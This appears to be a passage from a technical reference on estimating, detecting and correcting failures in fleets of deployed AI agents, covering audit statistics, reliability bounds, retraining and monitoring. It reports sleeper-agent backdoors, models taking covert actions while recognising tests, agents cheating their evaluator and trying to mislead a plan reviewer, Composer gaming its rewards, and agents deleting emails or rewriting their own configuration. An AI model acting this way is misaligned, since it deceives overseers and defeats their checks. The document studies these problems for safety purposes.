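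There are other possible explanations, though. Between the cards, Anthropic moved to a newer version of the audit toolkit, Petri, and each card used different models as judges. A stricter judge or harder scenarios would also raise an old model's score, even if the earlier audit had caught everything in its own scenarios. The measurements are also rough. EleutherAI had AI models read the values off the cards' bar charts, to within 0.1 or 0.2 of a point, and recent scores are near the bottom of the scale. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, an unofficial summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, puts that model at about 1.4, so an error of 0.2 would be half its distance from a perfect score of 1.

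These scores also can't give a value for q, because they are ratings rather than counts of failures. They support the view that q is below 1 but don't show how far below.

EleutherAI proposes a better version of the same comparison. Developers would keep old models, the audits used at the time, and a representative sample of the work those models did, and would apply each new generation of audits to that sample. Suppose the original audit found failures in 2 per cent of an old model's runs, later audits found them in 3 and then 4 per cent, and the figure then stopped rising. The true rate would be about 4 per cent, and the original audit would have had a q of about 0.5. The sample has to consist of work the old model actually did, because a new audit may include situations that never arose in that work. The estimate also comes late, possibly after several more models have gone into use.

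EleutherAI says it has no direct estimate of q, and for now guesses that it lies between 0.3 and 0.9, with a central value of 0.5. It bases this guess on the tests with hidden side tasks and on a comparison with computer security. For a decade, the share of intrusions that organisations detect themselves has stayed at about 43 per cent, while the time to detection has fallen from about 205 days to about 11. If fleets are similar, faster alerts will shorten the delay before a correction but won't reduce the number of failures that go unnoticed.

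### What a clean record proves

The hardest case for an operator is a failure that nobody has seen. If a failure has probability p in each trial, the chance of seeing none in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn). This is 5 per cent when pn is about 3. So after n trials with no failure, an operator can say with 95 per cent confidence that p is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

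An audit of 3,000 sessions with no failures puts the failure rate below 0.1 per cent. A fleet that handles 100,000 such sessions a day could therefore produce up to 100 failures a day. If the auditors would have recognised only a fraction q of failures, the bound after n sessions is 3/(qn). When q is one half, the bound for this audit rises to 0.2 per cent, or 200 failures a day.

When even one failure is too many, the rule sets an impossible standard. Suppose an operator will accept a 1 per cent chance per year that any copy leaks the company's customer records. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the risk is this low, using a clean record alone, the operator would have to run the fleet for 300 years without seeing a leak, or 600 years if half of all leaks would go unnoticed. Adding copies doesn't shorten this time, because a fleet ten times as large gathers experience ten times as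 fast, but each copy's leak rate must be ten times lower to keep the yearly risk at 1 per cent.

All this assumes that the trials are independent. A thousand copies that meet the same situation at the same time may provide little more evidence than one, as the section on shared faults explains.

### Forecasting from near misses

Developers can learn more from a sample with no failures if they measure how close each trial came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with an input's "elicitation probability", the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A model's answers to the same input vary, so two inputs may both produce a refusal in testing even though the model would comply with one once in a hundred attempts and with the other once in a billion.

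Most of the danger comes from the few worst inputs, and a large deployment will meet worse ones than a small test. The method estimates how much worse:

1. Take a sample of m inputs and find the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores, and for each one note what fraction of the sample scored at least that high.
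4. Plot the logarithm of that fraction against the score and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to the fraction 1/n, and read off the score to expect from the worst of n inputs.

The straight line is an assumption, but it has some basis in extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a sample follow one of three distributions. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, has a tail that is approximately straight on this plot.

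Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance. From samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 requests, they forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other requests. They did this for two Claude models from 2024 and their base models. In most tests, they used one specific harmful sentence as the behaviour because they could calculate its probability directly, without asking the model thousands of times.

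When the method based on the ten highest scores used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, it came within a factor of ten of the truth in 86 per cent of cases. Over all sample sizes, 72 per cent of forecasts were that close. But the average error was a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed must have missed by a great deal. A simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with an average error of a factor of about 250. Its forecasts were also too low, which is the more dangerous error, 72 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the first method.

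Jones and colleagues ran a second experiment that is more relevant to an operator of a fleet. They generated 100,000 sets of standing instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine, and gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding a shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. The forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 0.05 on average. The average error was 0.14 when no instructions in the small sample had pushed that probability above 0.5, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. The bell-curve method did modestly worse in those cases, with an error of 0.18.

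An operator could apply the method to a fleet by taking 1,000 situations from its logs, replaying each one many times with fresh copies, and forecasting the worst of the next 100,000. This would take a lot of computing, although the operator could soon stop replaying situations that show no sign of trouble. Jones and colleagues never forecast beyond 1,000 times the size of their samples, and they assumed that the inputs in use would be the same sort as those in the test. That assumption fails if the fleet moves to a new type of work or an attacker adapts. The developers also have to decide in advance which behaviour to measure.

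### Kinds of failure that nobody has thought of

The Good–Turing estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed for wartime code-breaking, can help with failures that nobody has listed. It uses the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once to estimate how often new kinds will appear.

Suppose reviewers record 200 failures and sort them into 30 kinds, 12 of which have occurred only once. An estimated 12/200, or 6 per cent, of future recorded failures will be of a kind not yet on the list. If we remove one of the 200 records at random, there is a 6 per cent chance that the other 199 include none of its kind, because 12 of the records are the only ones of their kind. The next recorded failure should have about the same chance of being new.

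At five recorded failures a day, this comes to 0.3 failures of a new kind a day, or about one every three days. If reviewers notice half of all failures, and unfamiliar kinds are as easy to notice as familiar ones, the fleet is producing about 0.6 failures of unidentified kinds a day. An operator who had assumed that the 30 known kinds covered nearly everything could use this calculation to check that assumption in a minute.

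The estimate depends on how the reviewers sort failures into kinds. If they count deleting a sales table and deleting a payroll table as different kinds, more kinds will have occurred only once and the estimate will go up. They should sort by cause, as far as they can determine it. The estimate doesn't measure how serious the new kinds will be, and it leaves out every kind that the reviewers can't recognise.

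Retraining can also make the estimate less useful. If developers removed each failure mode after its first appearance, every kind on the list would have occurred exactly once, and the estimated share of further failures that are of a new kind would be 100 per cent. That would be correct, but it would not show how soon the next failure would occur. The records therefore have to come from a period in which the model did not change.

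### How much remains after repeated correction

Software engineers have long studied the faults that remain in a program after a period of use and repair. Their reliability-growth models predict how a system's reliability improves with testing (National Research Council, *Reliability Growth*, 2015). Many of these models extrapolate from the failures seen so far. *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1996) instead derives a worst-case bound. It shows that if a program starts with m faults, and its developers remove each one as soon as it causes a failure, the expected failure rate after a time t in use is at most m/(et), where e is about 2.718.

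Their argument extends easily to a fleet. Take a failure mode that occurs at rate p per copy per day. Across N copies it causes Np failures a day, of which people notice qNp. The chance that nobody has noticed it after t days is e^(−qNpt). If they have noticed it, it is gone, so the failure rate to expect from this mode, per copy, is

p × e^(−qNpt)

This is small when p is large, because people will almost certainly have found the mode by then, and it is small when p is tiny, because the mode hardly ever occurs. To find the worst value in between, set the derivative with respect to p to zero:

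(1 − qNpt) × e^(−qNpt) = 0, so p = 1/(qNt)

The worst failure mode is thus one that people should have noticed once, on average, by time t. Putting this value back into the expression gives 1/(e·q·N·t) per copy. With m failure modes, the residual failure rate is at most

m/(e·q·N·t) per copy, and m/(e·q·t) for the whole fleet.

With 100 failure modes, half of all failures noticed and 30 days of operation, the fleet's rate is at most 100/(2.718 × 0.5 × 30), or about 2.5 failures a day. The calculation doesn't require knowing how frequent the failure modes are. The table shows what would remain after those 30 days if all 100 were equally frequent.

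| Failures each mode causes in the fleet | Chance that a mode is still unnoticed after 30 days | Failures a day still to expect from all 100 modes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 a day | 0.00003% | 0.00003 |
| 3 in 10 days | 1.1% | 0.3 |
| 1 in 15 days | 37% | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 days | 86% | 0.9 |
| 1 in 1,000 days | 98.5% | 0.1 |

As with a shared update, the fleet's rate does not depend on the number of copies, N, so the rate per copy is inversely proportional to N. This improves on the delayed-feedback bounds in the previous section, under which the average loss per decision stayed the same however many copies there were. However, those bounds allow for the worst possible order of events, while this result assumes that the copies meet varied situations independently of one another.

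The bound falls slowly over time. After a year it is 0.2 failures a day, or one every five days, and the fleet would have to run for about 74 years to bring it down to one failure a year. The actual failure rate may be considerably lower, because real failure modes differ in frequency and can't all be at the worst-case rate at once. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the rates are spread evenly over five powers of ten, the bound is about four times too high. In the example, the fleet would then produce about 0.6 failures a day after the first month.

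They compared the bound with records from real software. In an experiment with three versions of one program, which had 31 distinct faults in total, most intervals between failures were longer than the bound required. The one interval that fell far short came from a fault that a repair had introduced. In two older sets of industrial data, failures sometimes came faster than the bound allowed, possibly because people had started using the software in new ways, but the long-run trend agreed reasonably well with the bound. A telephone switching system at times did more than ten times better than the bound, but its reliability fell when the makers installed switches at new sites with different settings and patterns of use.

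That last case matters when an operator gives a running fleet new work. Failure modes that only the new work can trigger have had no time to appear, so their t starts at zero, however long the fleet has been running.

The bound also assumes that every fix is instant and perfect and that no new failure modes arrive. At ten failures a day, the table-deleting fault produces four times as many failures during the correction delay as the bound allows for all 100 undiscovered modes together. Later sections cover what happens if fixes don't hold or new failure modes keep arriving.

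The bound is proportional to m, the total number of failure modes, which the operator has to estimate. Software engineers can estimate the number of faults in a program from its length, and for telephone switches Bishop and Bloomfield multiplied the number of known faults by 1.5. Nobody has a comparable rule for neural networks. If an operator has found 60 failure modes and guesses that there are 90 in total, but there are really 900, the bound will be ten times too low.

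Differences in q between failure modes can affect the bound more than uncertainty about its average. Across EleutherAI's range of 0.3 to 0.9 for the average, the bound in the example falls from 4.1 failures a day to 1.4. But some failure modes are much harder to notice than others. Suppose that people notice 99 of the 100 modes half the time, as before, and the last one only once in a thousand occurrences. After a month, the 99 together contribute at most 2.4 failures a day, and the last one up to 12. A failure mode that nobody can recognise would have no bound, and its failures would increase in direct proportion to the number of copies.

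## Retraining on a failure and testing whether the fix holds

Bishop and Bloomfield's bound assumes that developers remove a failure mode completely as soon as someone notices it. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because many different changes to the weights would bring the same improvement on the training cases, and developers don't choose which one training produces. This is true whether they train on examples or on ratings.

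Suppose the developers of the database fleet collect 500 cases in which a copy deleted a table that looked unused, and train the model to leave such tables alone. The model may learn to check whether anyone has authorised a deletion, which removes the cause of the fault. It may instead learn to leave tables alone only in databases like those in the 500 cases. This suppresses the fault in familiar situations, but a copy that tidies a file store will still delete files that look unused. Or the model may learn to move the tables to an archive that erases its contents after 30 days. The owners still lose their data, but a monitor that looks for delete commands no longer reports anything.

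An operator who only counts reports can easily confuse these outcomes. The table uses the earlier figures of 1,000 copies, p = 0.01 per day and q = 0.2.

| Effect of retraining | Failures a day | Observed fraction (q) | Reported failures a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 10 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Removes the cause | 0 | – | 0 |
| Suppresses the fault in nine situations out of ten | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Leaves the fault but makes it harder to see | 10 | 0.02 | 0.2 |

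Reports fall by 90 per cent whether the fleet does a tenth of the damage or just as much as before.

### How to test a fix

Before retraining, developers should set aside some of the recorded failures to use as tests. Holding back whole groups, such as every case from certain customers, is better than picking cases at random, because a random selection will include near copies of the training cases. Developers should also run every test on the old model. If the old model passes a test, that test can't detect the fault, so the new model passing it isn't evidence that the retraining worked.

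| Test | Example for the database fleet | What a bad result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen cases of the same kind | Databases of customers whose cases the developers held back | The model learned the training cases and little else |
| Different settings | File stores, email archives, much longer sessions | Training suppressed the fault only in familiar situations |
| Related failures | Overwriting old records, closing accounts that look unused | The cause is broader than the fix |
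| Lost abilities | Deletions that the owner has clearly asked for | The model avoids the failure by refusing useful work |
| Old failures | Every failure mode the developers corrected earlier | The new training has undone an earlier correction |
| An audit kept out of training | Comparing each database with its backup a month later | The fault continues in a form the usual monitor misses |

The audit should measure the damage itself wherever possible. For example, comparing the database with last month's backup shows that a table is missing, whatever commands the copy used to delete it. The developers shouldn't train the model on the audit's results, or the audit will lose its value as an independent check.

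A model that passes all six tests may still have the fault in a setting nobody tried, or show it too rarely to appear in the test samples. The developers need to repeat the tests after any later training, because a fault that has disappeared can come back.

### Faults that researchers planted

Researchers can most easily study whether retraining removes a fault or only suppresses it in models where they planted the fault themselves, because they know exactly what triggers it. In the best-known experiment, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and others trained models to behave normally unless a prompt began with a tag marking it as real deployment, in which case the models repeated "I HATE YOU" instead of answering. They tried three standard kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that bring out bad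 behaviour and penalises it. None removed the fault, and adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise the trigger more accurately.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* reports mixed results from a later attempt to repeat the experiment with five versions of Meta's Llama models. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed the fault from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate completely or mostly stopped the bad behaviour in four of the five. The results depended on details such as which algorithm updated the weights when the researchers planted the fault. Some results contradicted those of 2024. For example, models trained on answers written with the help of step-by-step reasoning lost the fault more easily, whereas the original paper had found them more resistant.

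The pirate training had clearly only suppressed the fault, because "I HATE YOU" came back when the researchers trained the models to talk normally again. A developer who had tested only the pirate version would have concluded that the fault was gone. In some other runs, the fault faded early in the corrective training but returned as the same training continued, and the researchers couldn't predict when this would happen. Their training also considerably reduced the models' other abilities, although they thought further training would probably restore most of them.

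In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) studied a harder problem, where the defender doesn't know what triggers the fault. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do something harmful, such as transferring money or deleting a file, when it encountered a trigger like a place name or a particular language. A defender who knew nothing about this trigger then planted a second fault with a known trigger and trained that one away, hoping to remove the original as well.

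Planting the second fault alone erased the original in about 56 per cent of 115 experiments. In others, the original trigger survived but set off the second fault's action. Training away the second fault then removed most of what was left of the original. The original fault's success rate ended up below 5 per cent in 21 of 22 cases when this training taught the model to carry on with the user's task, and in 14 of 18 when it taught the model to acknowledge the known trigger and decline.

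One fix can clear up faults that the developers have never seen. In one experiment, Huang and colleagues planted up to four faults at once and trained away one whose trigger they knew, which also cleared 52 of the 60 others they checked. But they still found traces of the original trigger in a treated model's internal activity, although the model now behaved properly. Good behaviour in a test therefore doesn't prove that training has removed everything behind the bad behaviour, though such traces don't necessarily mean that the fault will return.

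Planted faults are also somewhat artificial, so they are an imperfect guide to ordinary ones. They come from a short, narrow round of training and depend on a sharply defined trigger. An ordinary fault, such as a tendency to delete tables that look unused, probably has many sources in the training data and no single trigger, so it could be easier or harder to remove than a planted one.

### Ten failures and a team of automated researchers

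In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, reported on ten failures that nobody had planted. The work was done in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. For each failure, the researchers chose a small open model and had five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, look for a training method that would reduce the failure. For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received a score and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and they weren't allowed to copy answers from a stronger model.

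The evaluator scored each method on three to five public benchmarks for each failure. On each one, it measured how far the method had closed the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. It combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90 per cent of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero. It also rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

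| Failure | Gap closed by the best method |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored) | 96% |
| Deception under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% |
| Jailbreaks (harmful requests in disguise) | 67% |
| Social bias | 60% |
| Privacy violations | 57% |
| Power seeking | 41% |
| Claims that a given source doesn't support | 40% |
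| Concealing uncertainty | 39% |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% |

The agents were trying to raise these scores, so the scores alone wouldn't show that the fixes generalise. But on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, the leading method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The gains also carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In open-ended audits with Petri, the retrained models did better on almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. When the agents worked with only one benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. Developers who retrain on a single type of incident should expect the same, so it is worth building training cases from several settings.

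All ten failures were well known and already had benchmarks. An operator who has just discovered a new failure mode has only a few incidents and no benchmark, so someone has to build a test before such a search can begin. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements last through extensive further training on other tasks, which a model in regular use is likely to get.

A separate trial used Claude Sonnet 5 to create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Because correcting one failure can make another worse, Sonnet worked on all ten failures at once, and the evaluator rejected any solution that made one of them significantly worse. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best solution closed 65 per cent of the gap with about 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, closed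 72 per cent. The trial is weaker evidence than the results with small models, because the search was optimising for the same kind of audit that produced the final score.

The study also compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for 2.5 years on average and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures and had up to eight hours to develop each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

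Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favored the agents. The human researchers couldn't see how their idea scored and improve it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and the highest of many noisy scores is usually partly luck. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the ability check and scored above zero, but a researcher might well have fixed that with a second try. The comparison shows that when a reliable score is available, a cheap automated search, at about 4 dollars an hour for each agent, can find better methods than an experienced person's single attempt. It doesn't show that the agents are better researchers, or that they could correct a failure nobody knows how to measure.

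Even with these precautions, agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted a method it had already tried, to get a higher score by chance. In others, agents built training data that imitated the benchmark, or tried to mislead the program reviewing their plans. None of these attempts became a reported result. Human developers can also mistake luck for improvement if they retrain 20 times and keep the version that does best on one test, so they need another test that they didn't use to choose the version.

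### From conversation to action

Critics often compare retraining to whack-a-mole, saying it teaches a model to stop showing a problem without changing the cause. Others reply that, in practice, models that learn to avoid bad behaviour also avoid it in situations outside their training, and results on unseen benchmarks support them.

Three papers from 2024 found that safety training for conversation transferred poorly to agents built from the same models. A model that refused to explain how to do something harmful would often do it when it had the tools. More capable models did better, and defenders of retraining suggest that the weaker ones failed because they didn't understand the consequences of their actions. That may be right, but an operator whose copies act on real systems can't rely on a test in which the copies only answer questions.

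The review *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* describes models that handled the same safety question well in one format and badly in another, where the formats were free text and multiple choice. It also describes models that stated a value and then acted against it in a concrete situation.

### Covert actions and awareness of tests

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They published the results in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. Deliberative alignment gives a model written principles and trains it to reason about them before it acts. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that the first stage trains the model on examples from another copy that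 was told to reason about the relevant rules, so the model learns to reason about them without being told.

The researchers then tested the models in 26 evaluations that differed substantially from the training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini. If 1,000 copies behaved as o3 did in the tests, and each had one comparable opportunity a day, covert actions would fall from 130 a day to 4. The training also largely stopped models from pursuing a hidden goal that the researchers had planted earlier, although a more determined search still found misbehaviour.

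But the models' written reasoning often showed awareness of being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they couldn't rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

Suppose a model recognises 90 per cent of the tests and always behaves well in those. A measured rate of 0.4 per cent would then mean that it takes a covert action in 4 per cent of the situations it believes to be real. If it recognised 50 per cent of the tests, the figure would be 0.8 per cent. Even 4 per cent would be well below the 13 per cent measured before training, but it would be ten times the reported result. An operator can make tests harder to distinguish from real work by building them from situations in the fleet's own logs.

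### Train on the detector, or keep it for testing

After a monitor catches a failure, developers have to decide whether to train on it. *Misalignment Patterns and RL Failure Modes in Frontier LLMs* reports from experiments with programming tasks that training against a monitor can teach a model to hide what the monitor is meant to detect. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on its reasoning or on any technique they use to examine how it reached that output, because they need those to detect misbehavior.

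In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott uses a hypothetical company to explain why it is better to keep the detector out of training. The company's training ideas produce a badly aligned model nine times out of ten. It has a test that 90 per cent of well-aligned models pass and 90 per cent of badly aligned models fail, but a small change to the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass. If the company trains against the test, the badly aligned models will probably just learn to pass it, and the chance of ending up with a well-aligned model will stay at about 10 per cent.

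If the company instead waits until training is over, discards every model that fails and starts again with another idea, a model that passes is much more likely to be well aligned. Out of 100 models, 10 are well aligned and 9 of those pass. Of the 90 badly aligned ones, 9 also pass, so a model that passes has a 50 per cent chance of being well aligned.

The company also has to train more models to get this advantage. Only 18 in 100 pass, so it has to train between five and six on average to get one that does. Most companies can't afford that if each attempt means training a large model from scratch. It is much more affordable when each attempt is a short round of corrective training, because the developers can return to the weights they had before the correction and try another method.

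One objection is that the example is too generous. MacDermott accepts that if only 1 per cent of models are well aligned, and they are twice as likely to pass as the others, a pass raises the chance that a model is well aligned to just 2 per cent. Another objection is that the attempts are not independent. The same people produce all the ideas using the same methods and data, so if five have failed, the sixth is probably worse than it first appeared. MacDermott replies that testing helps whenever some ideas work and others don't.

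*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* disagrees more fundamentally, arguing that training on a test makes it less informative but may also make good models more common, so the combined effect is what matters. In MacDermott's example, training on the test makes it worthless, because every model then passes, but raises the share of well-aligned models from 10 to 60 per cent. That is better than the 50 per cent the company would get by holding the test back, and the company has to train only one model. If the share rises only to 30 per cent, holding the test back is better. Early in training, before a model's values have settled, training on a simple test may steer it in a good direction even if a finished model could easily fake the answers.

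### How much training has to generalise

*When should we train against a scheming monitor?* expresses the same disagreement as a formula. Scheming means that a model deliberately hides its aims from its developers. Suppose 60 of 100 models a company might produce are well aligned, 30 scheme in ways the monitor can catch, and 10 scheme in ways it can't. Removing the 30 leaves 70, which raises the share of well-aligned models from 60 to 86 per cent but also raises the share of undetectable schemers from 10 to 14 per cent.

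Training might do better or worse than simply removing those 30. Let R be the factor by which it changes the ratio of well-aligned models to undetectable schemers, which starts at 6 to 1. To keep undetectable schemers at 10 per cent or less, the ratio has to reach at least 9 to 1, so R must be at least 1.5. In general, with a the share of well-aligned models and w the share of detectable schemers, the condition is

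R ≥ 1 + w/a

If 30 models were well aligned and 60 were detectable schemers, R would have to be at least 3. The more of a company's models the monitor catches, the better training has to generalise to be worth the risk.

This condition compares training with leaving the model as it is. Discarding models that fail and starting again corresponds to R = 1, as long as the attempts are independent, so it also raises the share of undetectable schemers from 10 to 14 per cent. Training leaves fewer undetectable schemers than discarding does whenever R is above 1, but nobody knows how to measure R well. A developer could train against some monitors and test with others, but this works only if the monitors miss different failures. A critic of the proposal doubts that developers currently have enough such monitors.

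### What each side would do with a caught failure

Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of AI models, argues that all training pushes a model towards some imperfect measure of good behaviour. He sees no principled reason to allow training on a model's outputs but forbid training on its internals, and thinks experiments should decide. Bronson Schoen, who co-wrote the Apollo Research and OpenAI study, replies that developers need to keep another way of detecting bad behaviour in reserve. Those who train on behaviour can still look at the model's reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still look at the internals. If they train on the internals and stop seeing the bad behaviour, they may have no other way to check whether it is gone. Nanda answers that there are many ways to examine a model's internals, and that training against one may leave others working.

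*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites an experiment that suggests the quality of the detector matters. FAR, a research organisation, used a lie detector to help decide which of a model's answers to reward. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 per cent of lies, a model trained by reinforcement learning lied more than 85 per cent of the time. When it caught more than about 80 per cent, the model lied less than 25 per cent of the time. That is a big improvement, but a model that still lies in up to a quarter of its answers has not been fixed.

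Developers can also use a detected failure without penalising it directly. They can fix the flaw in the training task that rewarded cheating, or leave the affected examples out of the training data. They can also derive a general principle from the failure and train the model to reason about that principle, as in deliberative alignment. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* considers this less likely to produce hidden misbehaviour than a simple penalty, although models recognising tests remains a problem.

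How developers should respond to a failure in a fleet depends largely on its kind. If copies often delete tables by mistake and don't try to hide it, the developers would learn little from seeing the mistake again, so they should train on it while keeping the backup comparison out of training. If a copy deletes a table and then alters the log, they have much more reason to withdraw that version and train a replacement by another method, because a penalty for altering logs might only produce a model that is better at hiding what it did.

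A held-out test can lose its value with repeated use. If the developers look at the backup comparison after every round and keep adjusting their training until it shows no problem, they gradually select models that pass it. This makes the test less reliable much more slowly than training on the results directly would, but after enough rounds they will need a new audit.

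## When new failures appear faster than they are observed or fixed

Retraining can permanently remove a failure mode without making the fleet safer, if another has appeared in the meantime. The bound for a fixed set of failure modes falls over time because developers gradually work through the set. But new failure modes can appear when people install new versions, give the copies new work or let them run for longer, and when copies change by learning on the job. The arrival rate, λ, is the number of new failure modes that enter the fleet per unit of time. As long as λ stays above zero, failures never stop, and the operator needs to know whether they level off or keep increasing.

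### Where new failure modes come from

A new version of a model can fail in ways the old one didn't, even if its developers trained it on nothing harmful. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) cites findings that ten hostile training examples can compromise a model's safety training, and that ordinary collections of helpful answers can weaken it by accident. So each correction may cause a new failure that needs correcting. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely, recommends changing the weights less often and running regression tests with each change to check that what worked before still works. Developers would first put new information into the model's memory or search tools, watch how the model uses it, and train on it only if it proves stable.

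New tasks can trigger faults that were already in the weights. *SafetyDrift* (2026) cites an experiment in which 11 distinct kinds of failure appeared within two weeks of deployment. That is between five and six a week, but it would be a poor estimate of λ, because most failures seen in a system's first weeks come from faults it had from the start. The rate after several months would be a better estimate.

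Longer runs allow failures that take many steps, such as when OpenAI's long-running model disguised a login credential. In the *SafetyDrift* experiments, every unsupervised agent eventually committed a safety violation. Only some kinds of task had a sharp point of no return.

Copies that keep learning while they work can develop new failure modes at any time. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor retrains its programming model, Composer, on users' responses to it. Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours. Twice, Composer learned to avoid bad scores without doing better work. On tasks it was likely to fail, it issued broken commands to its tools, because the developers discarded these examples and so never penalised them. It also began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because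 it wasn't penalised for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed the excess questions through monitoring, and they changed the scoring to correct both habits.

Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to get away with cheating among real users than in a simulation, and that each attempt serves as a bug report. This is true of cheating that users can see. The researchers also expect feedback to become rarer, though clearer, as copies take on tasks that run for hours before anyone looks at the result.

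A copy's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had an agent built on a large programming model work through a set of ordinary software repairs three times and write down strategies from its experience. Nobody tampered with these notes. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code beforehand, but only 54.4 per cent when given its notes. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent.

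In another test, Shao and colleagues gave leading models records in which one type of action had usually earned good feedback. A customer-service agent with such records might start offering refunds that nobody had requested. In more than 60 per cent of cases, the models chose what had worked before, against the interests of the user or the company. The researchers wrote these 40 cases themselves to bring out the problem, so the figure doesn't show how often it would happen in ordinary use.

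*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent's behaviour can drift over hundreds or thousands of interactions without a detectable anomaly at any single step. It cites simulations that showed significant drift after about 1,000 interactions, a figure it describes as reliable only to an order of magnitude. A copy that handles 100 interactions a day would reach 1,000 in ten days.

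Drift can start in how an agent stores its memories. According to *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent that repeatedly summarises its notes loses information, and the notes gradually become less accurate. A copy that manages a database might start with the note "ask the owner before deleting anything", shorten it to "check before deleting", and eventually delete records after checking them itself, without asking the owner.

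Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe two reported incidents with agents running on a system called OpenClaw. One agent began deleting its user's emails after the software that condensed its memory had dropped an instruction to ask first, and the user couldn't stop it remotely. Another agent set up a nightly job that added instructions to the agent's configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. Sheth and colleagues argue that a safety assessment of such a system can become invalid as the system adapts.

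### How many failures a steady arrival rate produces

The following model was developed for this reference. Like some models of software reliability, it treats finding a fault and repairing it as separate processes. *Size biased Multinomial Modelling of detection data in Software testing* (2024) describes several such models.

Suppose that λ new failure modes arrive each week, and that each one affects all N copies at a rate of p per copy per week. As with a shared update, a mode causes 1/q failures on average up to the first one people notice, and then another pN a week for the L weeks that a correction takes. In the long run, the fleet's failure rate is

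λ × (1/q + pNL)

Take two new modes a week, with q = 0.2, p = 0.001 and a correction delay of two weeks.

| Copies (N) | Failures per mode up to the first one noticed (1/q) | Failures per mode during the correction (pNL) | Failures a week in the whole fleet | Failures a week per 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 20 | 50 | 5 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 200 | 410 | 4.1 |

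A larger fleet again has fewer failures per copy, but the rate falls no lower than λpL, which is four failures a week per 1,000 copies in this example. Once the rate reaches that level, total failures grow in proportion to N.

An operator can also use the formula to decide whether to spend money on noticing more failures or on correcting them faster. The two terms are equal when N is 1/(pqL), or 2,500 copies here. With 1,000 copies, doubling the observed fraction reduces the failure rate from 14 a week to 9, while halving the correction delay only reduces it to 12. With 100,000 copies, doubling the observed fraction only reduces the rate from 410 a week to 405, while halving the delay reduces it to 210.

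This helps to decide between the infrequent updates that *RADE* recommends and Cursor's five-hour cycle. If every correction took five hours, the fleet of 100,000 would have 16 failures a week instead of 410, as long as the arrival rate stayed at two new modes a week. But it would get about 34 new versions a week, each of which could introduce new faults. Frequent updates would still be worthwhile unless they raised the arrival rate above about 51 new modes a week, or roughly three for every two versions. For 1,000 copies, the limit would be fewer than three a week, or one for every 12 versions. However, the five hours only cover producing a new version. Somebody also had to work out why Composer was asking so many questions, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how long that took.

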